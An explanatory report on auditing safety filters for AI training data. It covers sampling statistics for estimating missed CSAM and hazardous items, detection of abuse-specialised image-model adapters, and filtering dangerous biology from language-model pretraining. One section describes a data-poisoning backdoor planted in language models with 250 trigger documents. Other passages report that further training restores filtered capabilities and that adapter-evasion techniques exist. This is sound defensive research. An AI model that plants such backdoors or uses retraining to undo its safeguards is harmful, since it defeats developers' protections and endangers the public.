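Suppose the auditor samples 10,000 items from the 10 million with the highest scores and another 10,000 from the remaining 990 million. The first sample contains 50 hazardous items, so the auditor estimates that there are about 50,000 in that group. The second sample contains none. A simple random sample of 20,000 would have included only about one of those 50,000, so stratified sampling gives a much better estimate of the misses near the threshold.

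Sampling the two groups separately gives a weaker guarantee about the whole dataset than a simple sample does. The low-scoring group could still hold as many as 365,000 hazardous items, and the upper limit for both groups together is about 430,000. If the auditor had used the simple sample and found one hazardous item, the limit would have been about 237,000. To report a total of about 50,000, the auditor has to assume that almost all the low-scoring items are harmless. That assumption would be wrong if the classifier gave low scores to a type of image it had never learned to recognise. Scoring the items with a second classifier, trained on different data, would reduce this risk.

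*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tests stratified sampling on a large set of online comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. The researchers built a keyword filter, hid the labels, and revealed only those of the comments they sampled. They compared ways of grouping the comments and dividing the sample among the groups, and could check the results because every comment had a label. No auditor has a complete set of labels for abuse images in a web scrape. The researchers then used the best method to estimate the recall of content moderation on Reddit.

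### Planting known items

Auditors can also add known hazardous items to a dataset and count how many the filter catches. If it flags 188 of 200 planted items, its estimated recall is 94%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If an authorised reviewer then confirms 940 other flagged items as hazardous, the dataset originally held about 940 ÷ 0.94 = 1,000 of them, and about 60 remain.

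If the filter catches all of 300 planted items, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate. This calculation does not depend on how rare the material is, so a few hundred planted items can replace a random sample of millions.

However, the planted items have to resemble the relevant ones already in the dataset. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that relevant items found by reviewing what a filter flagged do not represent all relevant items. An auditor who planted images that a similar filter had caught before would overestimate recall. Unaltered images from a hash list would be useless for testing a scan that uses the same list, because the scan would catch nearly all of them. The auditor could plant cropped or compressed copies instead, but the result would apply only to those kinds of alteration.

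A classifier that scores each item separately will give a planted image the same score in a test folder as in the dataset. Planting is therefore most useful for checking the whole process, including the steps before and after the classifier. The process might skip damaged files, or a human reviewer might reject a correct flag. With abuse images, an authorised body would have to run the process on its own computers and delete every planted image afterwards.

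### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture, the fish-counting method that gave a rough total for LAION-5B, needs no planted items. Suppose one detector finds 800 hazardous items and another finds 600, with 400 in common. The second detector found half of the first one's 800, so its 600 should be about half of the total:

total = 800 × 600 ÷ 400 = 1,200

Together the detectors found 800 + 600 − 400 = 1,000 different items, so they missed about 200. The margin of error from chance is only about 50 either way.

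That small margin does not account for blind spots the detectors share. Suppose the dataset also holds 800 images of a new kind that neither detector recognises. The detectors would still find 800 and 600 items with 400 in common, and the estimated total would still be 1,200. But the true total would be 2,000, and the detectors would have missed 1,000 items, five times the estimated 200.

The estimated total can also be too high. This happens when one detector mostly finds photographs and the other mostly finds drawings, so few items are on both lists.

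An auditor should therefore choose detectors that work in different ways. Hash matching and a classifier suit this purpose, but they are not independent if the classifier trained on images from the hash list. With three or more detectors, the auditor can test for some kinds of dependence, though not for items that every detector misses. An authorised reviewer must also confirm the flagged items before the calculation, because two detectors may wrongly flag the same harmless images.

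### When the reviewer is wrong

All these estimates treat the reviewer's judgment as correct, but experts often disagree about which legal documents are relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a review of 45,004 documents from an opioid industry archive. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the junior lawyers had accepted.

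Such disagreement helps explain why the Illinois court regarded recall of 70% to 80% as good. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert reviewed an entire collection and a second expert judged the work, recall would be about 65%, even if both were competent.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest correcting for hazardous items that a reviewer misses by dividing the upper limit by the lowest share of hazardous items the reviewer could be expected to recognise. If that share is two-thirds, the upper limit for a sample of 10,000 with no hits rises from 300,000 hazardous items in a billion to 450,000. The share is hard to know, and estimating it requires a separate test of the reviewer.

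Reviewers also raise false alarms. In a sample of 5.4 million images from LAION-5B, about three should match the suspected entries. A reviewer who wrongly judged one harmless image in 10,000 to be abusive would add about 540 false alarms. A second reviewer could recheck all 543 flagged images in an hour and a half, at ten seconds each. Looking for abuse images that the first reviewer missed would mean viewing the other 5.4 million again.

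### A sample of Grok's images

Random sampling is much easier when the material is common, as sexualised images were on the social media platform X in early 2026. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X in one click with Grok, an AI chatbot. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January.

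CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in those 11 days. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which suggests about 3 million in total. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images (0.5%) that appeared to show children. CCDH scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338, but sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. A random sample of 20,000 entries from LAION-5B would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the suspected abuse images.

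CCDH's researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, and they counted a broader category that includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The 23,000 figure is therefore not an estimate of illegal images, though some of the images counted may be illegal. If the precautions kept reviewers from seeing the most serious images, the count may leave those out.

An AI-assisted process picked out images that might show children, and people then checked that the person in each was clearly under 18. That check could remove false alarms but not find children the AI process had missed. It also excluded teenagers whose age was unclear, so the count of children is more likely to be too low than too high.

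The estimate of 3 million depends more heavily on the AI tool. CCDH gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A tool with perfect precision and about 90% recall would have this score, and so would one with about 90% precision and perfect recall. The true total would be about 3.3 million in the first case and about 2.7 million in the second. The margin of error from sampling is only about 30,000 either way.

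The New York Times (2026) made a separate estimate by running two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women and the other judged whether they were sexual, and the newspaper then checked a selection by hand. It estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is about 200,000 a day, compared with CCDH's 273,000 a day for people of any age or gender. The two estimates are reasonably close given their different definitions, but both relied on AI classifiers, which may have made some of the same mistakes.

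## What missed images do to a trained model

Sampling can estimate how many hazardous items a filter has left in a dataset, but not what a model learns from them. A few thousand images among billions may teach a model nothing or enable it to generate similar ones. This is hard to test with CSAM because generating it is illegal.

Ana-Maria Creţu of CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and her colleagues ran the test with a lawful substitute. They removed pictures of children from two datasets, trained image generators on the rest, and counted how many prompts it took to get a picture of a child wearing glasses. They presented the study, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

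### Why removing abuse images is not enough

As the Internet Watch Foundation warned, a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sexual activity, so deleting every abuse image from a dataset is not enough to prevent the model from generating new ones.

To prevent this, the developer has to remove at least one of the two concepts. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations. Creţu's team tested this approach, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Other researchers had earlier removed all people from a dataset. They could not get the resulting model to draw a person, but a model like that has few uses.

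### A game between attacker and developer

The team defined success as a game with three steps:

1. The attacker may first change the model by training it further.
2. The attacker enters a prompt, and the model produces an image.
3. A judge decides whether the image shows what the attacker wanted. If it does, the attacker wins.

In most of the experiments, the judges were people recruited online, who rated how confident they were that an image showed a child wearing glasses. If the attacker wins one round with probability r, the chance of winning at least once in n rounds is

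1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The team measured difficulty as the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95%.

A strong barrier would require an extremely small r. The researchers give 20 years as an example of how long a developer might want to hold an attacker back. An attacker who generated an image every five seconds could make about 126 million attempts in that time, so r would have to be below about one in 42 million. By the rule of three, a developer could confirm a rate that low only by generating about 126 million images with no successes.

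### What the filter left behind

The team compared more than 20 ways of detecting children, including software that estimates age from faces, models that answer questions about pictures, and keyword searches of captions. On about 10,000 labelled pictures of people, the best combination found 93.9% of those that showed a child, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the others.

The researchers used this filter on two public datasets. CC3M contains general web pictures with cleaned-up captions, and LAION-Face contains the pictures from LAION-5B's smaller predecessor that show faces.

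| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Estimated images of children | 161,000 | 4.1 million |
| Share of those that the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Estimated images of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Share of remaining images that show children | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Prompts needed after filtering | at most 12 | at most 9 |

Needing 12 prompts means that slightly more than one in five succeeds. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) estimates that filtering added up to about 10 prompts to the effort required. It predicts that filtering will work even less well on the billions of images behind commercial models, because the same detection rate would leave more images of children in the data. That is plausible, but the evidence for a trend is thin because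 it comes from two datasets that differ in content and captions as well as size.

The filter also raised the apparent age of the children in successful images, which the number of prompts does not show. Raters judged them to be about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight before filtering. An image counted as a success if a rater was even slightly confident that it showed a child, so some of these images may show people who could pass for adults. The filter evidently made young children harder to produce than teenagers. That does not solve the legal problem, because the US definition of CSAM covers everyone under 18.

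A small obstacle can also help a company that runs its model on its own servers and monitors its users. If the monitoring catches each attempt half the time, someone who needs two attempts escapes notice a quarter of the time, but someone who needs 12 escapes only about once in 4,000. The researchers note that an attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts, which would weaken this advantage.

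Filtering gave almost no protection once an attacker could train the model further. After the team trained the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, the LAION-Face model needed no more prompts than its unfiltered counterpart, and the CC3M model needed one more. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, because its developer lets people download it. Filtering also made no measurable difference when the team adapted models to depict a particular child.

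To test whether a perfect filter would do better, the team used a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image generator, was trained. About 100 attempts to generate the character by prompting alone all failed. After the team trained the model further on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses.

Perfect filtering thus stopped people who could only enter prompts, but not those who could retrain the model. The protection against prompting may not carry over to children. A model trained on many images of adults has already learned most of what a child looks like, so it might come closer to generating one than Stable Diffusion came to generating a cartoon character missing from its training data.

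### Side effects on ordinary pictures

The filter deleted about 27% of each dataset, although only 7% of the images in CC3M and 12% of those in LAION-Face showed children. When prompted for a "mother", models trained on the filtered data generated older women, and according to Koltermann the babies that had often appeared in such images were gone. The LAION-Face model also became worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures with a face in them show a child.

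A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it could have missed these problems. Filters with fewer false positives corrected the age of the mothers on LAION-Face, but made playgrounds harder to produce on CC3M. Part of the damage therefore comes from removing images of children, so a more precise detector would not prevent it.

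### How well glasses stand in for abuse

Creţu's team chose glasses because, like nudity, they can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see the person as a child. But the test images show faces and mostly clothed people, while abuse images may show no face at all. The researchers say that CSAM is more complex than their proxy and that a model's abilities may differ between the two, which they cannot check because the experiment would be illegal.

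An attacker would need more than 12 prompts if abuse images are harder for a model to put together than a child with glasses, but might need fewer if commercial models combine concepts better than the small ones in the study. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the figure of 12 does not estimate how hard it is to produce CSAM.

Another weakness of the proxy is that the pictures of children the filter missed probably included some children wearing glasses. If 2% of them did, about 200 such pictures remained in CC3M and about 10,000 in LAION-Face, and the models could have learned the combination directly from them. A developer who had removed nearly all abuse images would leave far fewer direct examples, so a model would have to combine the concepts itself. The Pokémon experiment is better evidence that models can do this, since probably few if any of its 200 training pictures showed the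 character in glasses.

The filter was supposed to produce models that could not generate images of children, but the filtered models still could. This finding does not depend on the proxy. A company that says it has made its model safe by removing children from the training data should at least have to show that the model no longer generates images of them. This test is legal and needs no stand-in for abuse.

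### How many missed items matter

Under US law, knowingly keeping even one abuse image is an offence, and its circulation harms the child, whether or not a model learns anything from it. A model's capabilities may depend on the number of examples it was trained on, so the missed images could be too few to affect the model but still far more than the law allows.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images a model needs before it can imitate a person's face or an artist's style. They chose 400 names in each of four groups and counted how many images of each were in Stable Diffusion's training data. They then generated 1,000 images per name, used recognition software to score the resemblance, and looked for the count at which the scores jumped.

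| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Classical artists | 112 | 185 |
| Modern artists | 198 | 241 |

When 15 people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their judgments agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time. The thresholds are still rough, because Verma and colleagues compared different names within finished models instead of training new models on different numbers of images. Counting images was also difficult. One actor seemed to have only 172 until the researchers included another spelling of the name, which raised the count to more than 12,000. The kind of image matters too. The model imitated another celebrity poorly despite 706 images, only six of which showed that person alone.

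Suppose that a model could learn to draw children from 364 images, the threshold for learning a celebrity's face. To leave fewer than that, a filter would have to find 99.8% of the images of children in CC3M and 99.99% of those in LAION-Face. "Child" is a much broader concept than one person's face, so the real threshold could be very different. But if the threshold is fixed, whatever its size, a filter needs higher recall as the dataset grows.

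These thresholds are harder to apply to abuse images. The 1,008 confirmed entries in LAION-5B far exceed all of them if a model treats the entries as examples of one subject. If the entries show many different children, with a few images of each and no consistent captions, the number of images of any one child may fall well below the thresholds. The thresholds also concern imitation of a subject in new pictures, but a model can sometimes reproduce a particular training image, and duplicates make this more likely. The Stanford audit found up to eight copies of some images, so removing duplicates is worthwhile even when nobody can tell which images are illegal.

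### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that the number of items can matter more than their share of the data. It reports an experiment on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a language model's training data to change how the model behaves. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

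Each planted document contained some ordinary text, then a rare trigger phrase, then gibberish. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense. They trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave most of the larger ones proportionally more clean text.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The team saw the same pattern when it trained existing models further, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples an attacker needed.

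Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier research had found harder to plant. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and later training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted behaviour survives the safety training companies give models before release.

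Planted documents also differ greatly from missed ones. All 250 planted documents trained the same simple behavior, and their trigger was so rare that the clean text did little to counteract it. The items that a filter misses by accident, whether abuse images or papers on dangerous biology, vary widely and overlap with harmless material. A model might need many more than 250 of them to learn something dangerous, or fewer if a single document contains the crucial fact, so an auditor should not treat 250 as a safe limit.

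The result shows why an auditor should report the estimated number of missed items as well as their rate. If a filter leaves one hazardous document in every ten million, 100 remain in a dataset of a billion documents and 1,000 in a dataset of ten billion. The elusion rate is the same, but in this experiment 100 documents were too few for the attack to work and 1,000 would have been more than enough. To rule out 250 hazardous documents in a billion with 95% confidence, a reviewer would have to read about 12 million randomly chosen documents and find no hazardous ones.

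### Checking a model without producing an image

Since nobody can say how many missed images are too many, an auditor might prefer to test the finished model. Two new methods do this by examining the model's internals, without generating any images. Both look for *adapters* (also called LoRAs, for low-rank adaptation), small files that people add to an open-weight image generator to specialise it, for example in one artist's style. Offenders make and trade adapters specialised for abuse images.

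Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a method called Gaussian probing at MIT, Boston University and Thorn. It relies on the way most image generators work: they start from random noise and remove the noise in steps until a picture appears. The method has four stages:

1. Add the adapter to the model and feed the model random noise, with no prompt.
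2. At each step, record the activity in chosen layers inside the model.
3. Average these records over all the steps and over many samples of noise, without ever turning the result into an image.
4. Give the averages to a classifier trained on adapters whose purpose is already known.

The researchers tested the method on about 1,000 ordinary and adult-content adapters from CivitAI, an adapter-sharing site, and on 126 adapters specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations held the CSAM adapters throughout. Each adapter was scored by a classifier that had not been trained on it.

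| Image generator | CSAM adapters | Found | Highest plausible miss rate | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% | under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% | 4.2% |

The fourth column is a 95% limit calculated from the size of each test. It assumes that the adapters were independent. If one person made several similar ones, the test was easier than it looks. The researchers do not say where the adapters came from, for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check that assumption.

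In *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an article from MIT's news office, Zewe says the method identified these adapters "with 100 percent accuracy". That figure is recall: the method flagged all of these adapters, but it also flagged some from the other groups. The researchers think a few of the flagged adult-content adapters may have been trained on abuse images, but they regard the flagged ordinary ones as mistakes.

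Those mistakes would matter on a large site. Suppose a site checks 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM. If the method finds all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one flag in 11 is correct. At the false-positive rate for FLUX.1-dev, about one in 43 is correct. The site could not check the flagged adapters by generating images, but it could block them all or look for other evidence, such as the uploader's description.

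### Fingerprints in the weights

Descriptions are poor evidence because uploaders can leave things out or lie. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, looked at 63,288 adapters on a large hosting site and found detailed training records for only 21%. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore read a fingerprint directly from an adapter's weights, the numbers stored in the file, without running the model.

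An adapter changes a layer of the model by adding a matrix ΔW to the weights already there. In the simplest case,

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

so that when the layer receives an input x, the adapter adds

ΔW x = γ (aᵀx) w

Here *a* determines which inputs trigger the change, *w* is the direction of what the adapter adds, and γ is its strength. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers *w* whatever the strength. In a real adapter the matrix is more complicated, and the method takes the direction of its largest effect. The fingerprint is the list of these directions across many layers, and a simple classifier learns to tell fingerprints apart.

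The researchers trained 957 harmless adapters on subjects such as birds, textures and faces. They used age as a proxy for CSAM, with 300 adapters trained on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of a group above a random outsider. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The fingerprints scored 0.993 on age. The age classifier never made a confident guess when applied to 627 adapters unrelated to age.

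Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same age test. It was slightly better than the fingerprints at sorting all seven kinds of subject, and combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on only 126 real CSAM adapters, while Africa and colleagues had many more adapters but none that involved abuse or any sexual content. A detector that recognises children's faces would presumably also flag an adapter trained on family photographs, so a hosting site would need a further check for sexual content.

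Someone trying to hide an adapter's purpose might alter its weights. Both teams found that their methods still worked after some alterations that leave an adapter's behaviour unchanged. But the fingerprint team also found two evasion techniques that worked moderately well, and withheld the details. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026), the abstract of a separate proposal, suggests combining several kinds of check. This might make evasion harder, but the abstract leaves the experiments to future work.

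### Stray images in a huge dataset

An auditor cannot use either method to determine whether a few abuse images slipped into the training data of a large model. Both methods detect adapters trained mainly on one kind of material. The fingerprint team tested weaker signals by mixing faces into the training images of unrelated adapters. When 5% to 10% of the images were faces, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.88, so the signal was present but unreliable. The suspected entries in LAION-5B made up about 0.00006% of the dataset, roughly 90,000 times less than 5%.

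With an adapter, the auditor can also obtain the original model and see what the adapter changes. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version without the suspect images. Training a second model on a cleaner dataset for comparison would be very expensive, and the auditor would first have to know which images to leave out. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their approach can work on models trained from scratch, and Zewe reports that they hope to try.

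Even if an adapter passed both tests, its base model might already be able to produce abuse images. Proof of exactly which data a developer used would not rule this out either, since the data could be entirely legal.

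## Filtering dangerous biology out of text

Language models learn biology from papers, textbooks, news articles and forum posts, and a small part of that text could help someone start an outbreak. Developers can try to delete the dangerous text before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; conference version, ICLR 2026) describes a filter built by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. A team at Anthropic ran a similar experiment. Both teams reduced their models' hazardous knowledge, but neither measured how much hazardous text its filter had missed in real training data. Other evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic is less favourable.

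### Why hash lists do not work for text

Nobody keeps a list of confirmed dangerous biology texts as hotlines do for abuse images. A list of hashes would be of little use anyway, because changing one word gives a document a new cryptographic hash. Software that compares overlapping runs of words can find lightly edited copies, but it can miss the same fact restated in different words or in another language, and a model may learn the fact from any version.

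Experts also disagree about what is dangerous. People who develop vaccines need to know how viruses enter cells and change as they spread, and some of that knowledge could help an attacker. A filter that removes all of it would leave a model of little use in medicine.

Labelled examples are also hazardous to share. O'Brien and colleagues published the instructions they gave an AI model for labelling documents but blanked out the criteria, so another team cannot repeat the labelling exactly.

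The law usually allows people to read text about dangerous biology, so O'Brien and colleagues could print randomly chosen examples of the documents their filter deleted.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

The team used a proxy instead of truly dangerous material. WMDP-Bio is a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. It comes with a collection of 24,453 papers on the same subjects, which researchers must apply to download, and another of 66,360 papers on general biology. The filter targeted documents containing the kind of knowledge found in the restricted papers.

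The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from the target papers. It flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. A classifier scores the flagged documents, and the program deletes those above a threshold. The classifier reads long documents in pieces, and one high-scoring piece is enough to delete the whole document.

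The team worried that a classifier trained only on scientific papers would miss the same knowledge in a lecture or a news article. It therefore had an AI model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and had another AI model label web pages. The classifier's training set looked like this:

| Source | Target documents | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from expert-made collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
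| AI rewrites of those originals | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by an AI model | 6,485 | 53,051 |

Only about 37% of these examples are original documents from the expert collections. The AI model that labelled the web pages was told to count borderline cases as targets. The team put all rewrites of a given paper in either the training data or the test data, never both.

### What the published error rates cover

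O'Brien and colleagues give precision and recall for the keyword stage:

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Originals and rewrites | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus web pages | 98.2% | 44.0% |

They give neither figure for the classifier.

The 98% recall may not hold for the web. The specialist terms and the test papers came from different parts of the same paper collection. Adding web pages did not make the test harder, because the team had picked them from pages that the keyword stage had already flagged. This excluded any page that discussed the same subject without the listed terms. The table shows recall rising from 98.0% to 98.2% with the web pages added, as it would if the keyword stage caught all 1,027 target pages among them.

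The AI model labeled 11% of about 75,000 flagged web pages as targets, so roughly nine in ten of the keyword stage's deletions were probably unnecessary. This is a better estimate than the test's 44% precision, which also does not apply to the web because more than a third of the test documents were targets.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many target documents the filter missed. The main training dataset held 410 million web documents, and the keyword stage deleted 8.42% of them, or about 34.5 million. If 11% of those were targets, it removed about 3.8 million target documents. About 80,000 would remain at 98% recall, and almost a million at 80% recall.

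O'Brien and colleagues say that they did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They argue that recall must have been high enough because their models scored close to chance on some tests. That is a reasonable conclusion about the models, but it does not show how many target documents remain in the dataset.

The deleted documents that the team printed show how broad the filter was. Both stages flagged, for example, a paper on hepatitis B, a paper on Crohn's disease, a report on oil prices during the pandemic, and an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic.

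### What the filtered models knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in academic papers and worked questions. The team replaced deleted documents with other text, so every model was trained on the same amount.

The "strong" filter used only the keyword stage throughout. The "weak" filter added the classifier for the final mixture, which kept some of the documents the keyword stage flagged.

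| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | 0 | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed from final mixture | 0 | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge, average | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either version of WMDP-Bio. The original questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. For the multiple-choice version, the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. In the other version, the model is never shown the four answers together. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and counts the most likely one as the model's choice.

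A useful measure is how much of the score above chance the filter removed. For the weak filter on the multiple-choice version, this is

(43.0 − 34.0) ÷ (43.0 − 25.0) = 50%

On one version of the test, the strong filter removed 42% of the models' advantage over chance, and the filtered models kept half or more of that advantage. On the other version, the weak filter removed 84% of the advantage and the strong filter removed all of it, leaving the models close to chance.

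Some of that remaining advantage may come from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on biology texts that an AI model had deliberately filled with errors. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although false documents should not teach correct answers. The researchers suspect the texts made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

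General knowledge hardly changed. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary on the organisation's blog, says this surprised the team because the keyword stage removes nearly a tenth of the training data. A developer can apparently tolerate many false positives if there is plenty of other text to replace them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

### Retraining the model or giving it the answer

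The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge, as someone who downloaded the filtered models might, by training them on the target papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with the best protections the team could add after the original training. One such protection, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge.

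The attack in this test used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the amount the models had originally trained on, and took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do this could easily continue. They think good training text would be harder to obtain, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle may be smaller than it sounds, because the target papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research.

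Filtering failed when the model was given the information directly. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of target papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied abstract.

This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a paper could read it without a model. But a model may still help by explaining the paper or combining it with others. A company that controls access to its model could also use this weakness by training the model on filtered data and letting only approved scientists connect it to a database of sensitive papers.

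### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a test at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They compared several ways of finding hazardous text:

| Method | How it finds hazardous documents |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples |
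| Prompted classifier | A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, applies written rules |
| Comparing two models | A model that has seen hazardous text finds the document much easier to predict than an ordinary model does |
| FastText | A very cheap classifier looks at words and pairs of words |
| Name matching | A program measures how often names from a warning list appear |

The team had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so it generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version that does not refuse requests answered hazardous WMDP questions, and the ordinary version answered harmless science questions. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. The prompted classifier may have had an advantage because it used the same model that had written the test documents.

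Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training dataset, so the team used the small classifier, both alone and in combination with other methods. It then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the reduction is

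(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25.0) = 33%

Scores on ordinary science, prose and code did not drop significantly. The team tried several thresholds and this result comes from one of them, so it may make the filter look somewhat better than it is.

When Chen and colleagues combined the small classifier with the prompted one in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The method with the best test score had made the filter worse, which they suggest is because real training documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. They also read samples of what the small classifier had flagged and found them correctly labelled, but these samples could not show what it had missed.

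This gives auditors good reason to distrust a high score on synthetic documents. The test did not rank the methods correctly, so it could hardly be used to reliably estimate how much hazardous text remained.

### Less favourable evidence

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company reused a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. After both models were trained further to stop them refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, and the paper concluded that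 filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

The comparison mostly tests the halving, which is much weaker than filtering. If 1,000 documents contain a fact, halving leaves 500, while a filter with 98% recall leaves 20. The paper does not say whether o4-mini's data had also been through the GPT-4o filter. If it had, the comparison does not test that filter. The two models may also differ in other ways that affect their knowledge of biology.

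A second experiment at OpenAI is more worrying. The team imitated a well-funded attacker by training gpt-oss to comply with dangerous requests, search the web and solve biology problems. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the training it did better than human experts. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Filtering evidently did not prevent the model from becoming very capable with the right training and tools, though nobody can tell how much the filtering helped without an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss to compare.

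Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later wrote on X that in the company's own attempts, removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought a filter strong enough to make a model truly unhelpful with such weapons would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the model much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor what users ask and what the model answers.

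The post includes no scores, model sizes or error rates. Some of its claims are predictions, such as that filtering will matter less as models do more of their own research. The post is useful evidence of what a leading company decided, but outsiders can check little of it.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may be about how to describe the same size of effect. Anthropic reported a 33% reduction relative to chance, which amounts to about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release could fairly call that small.

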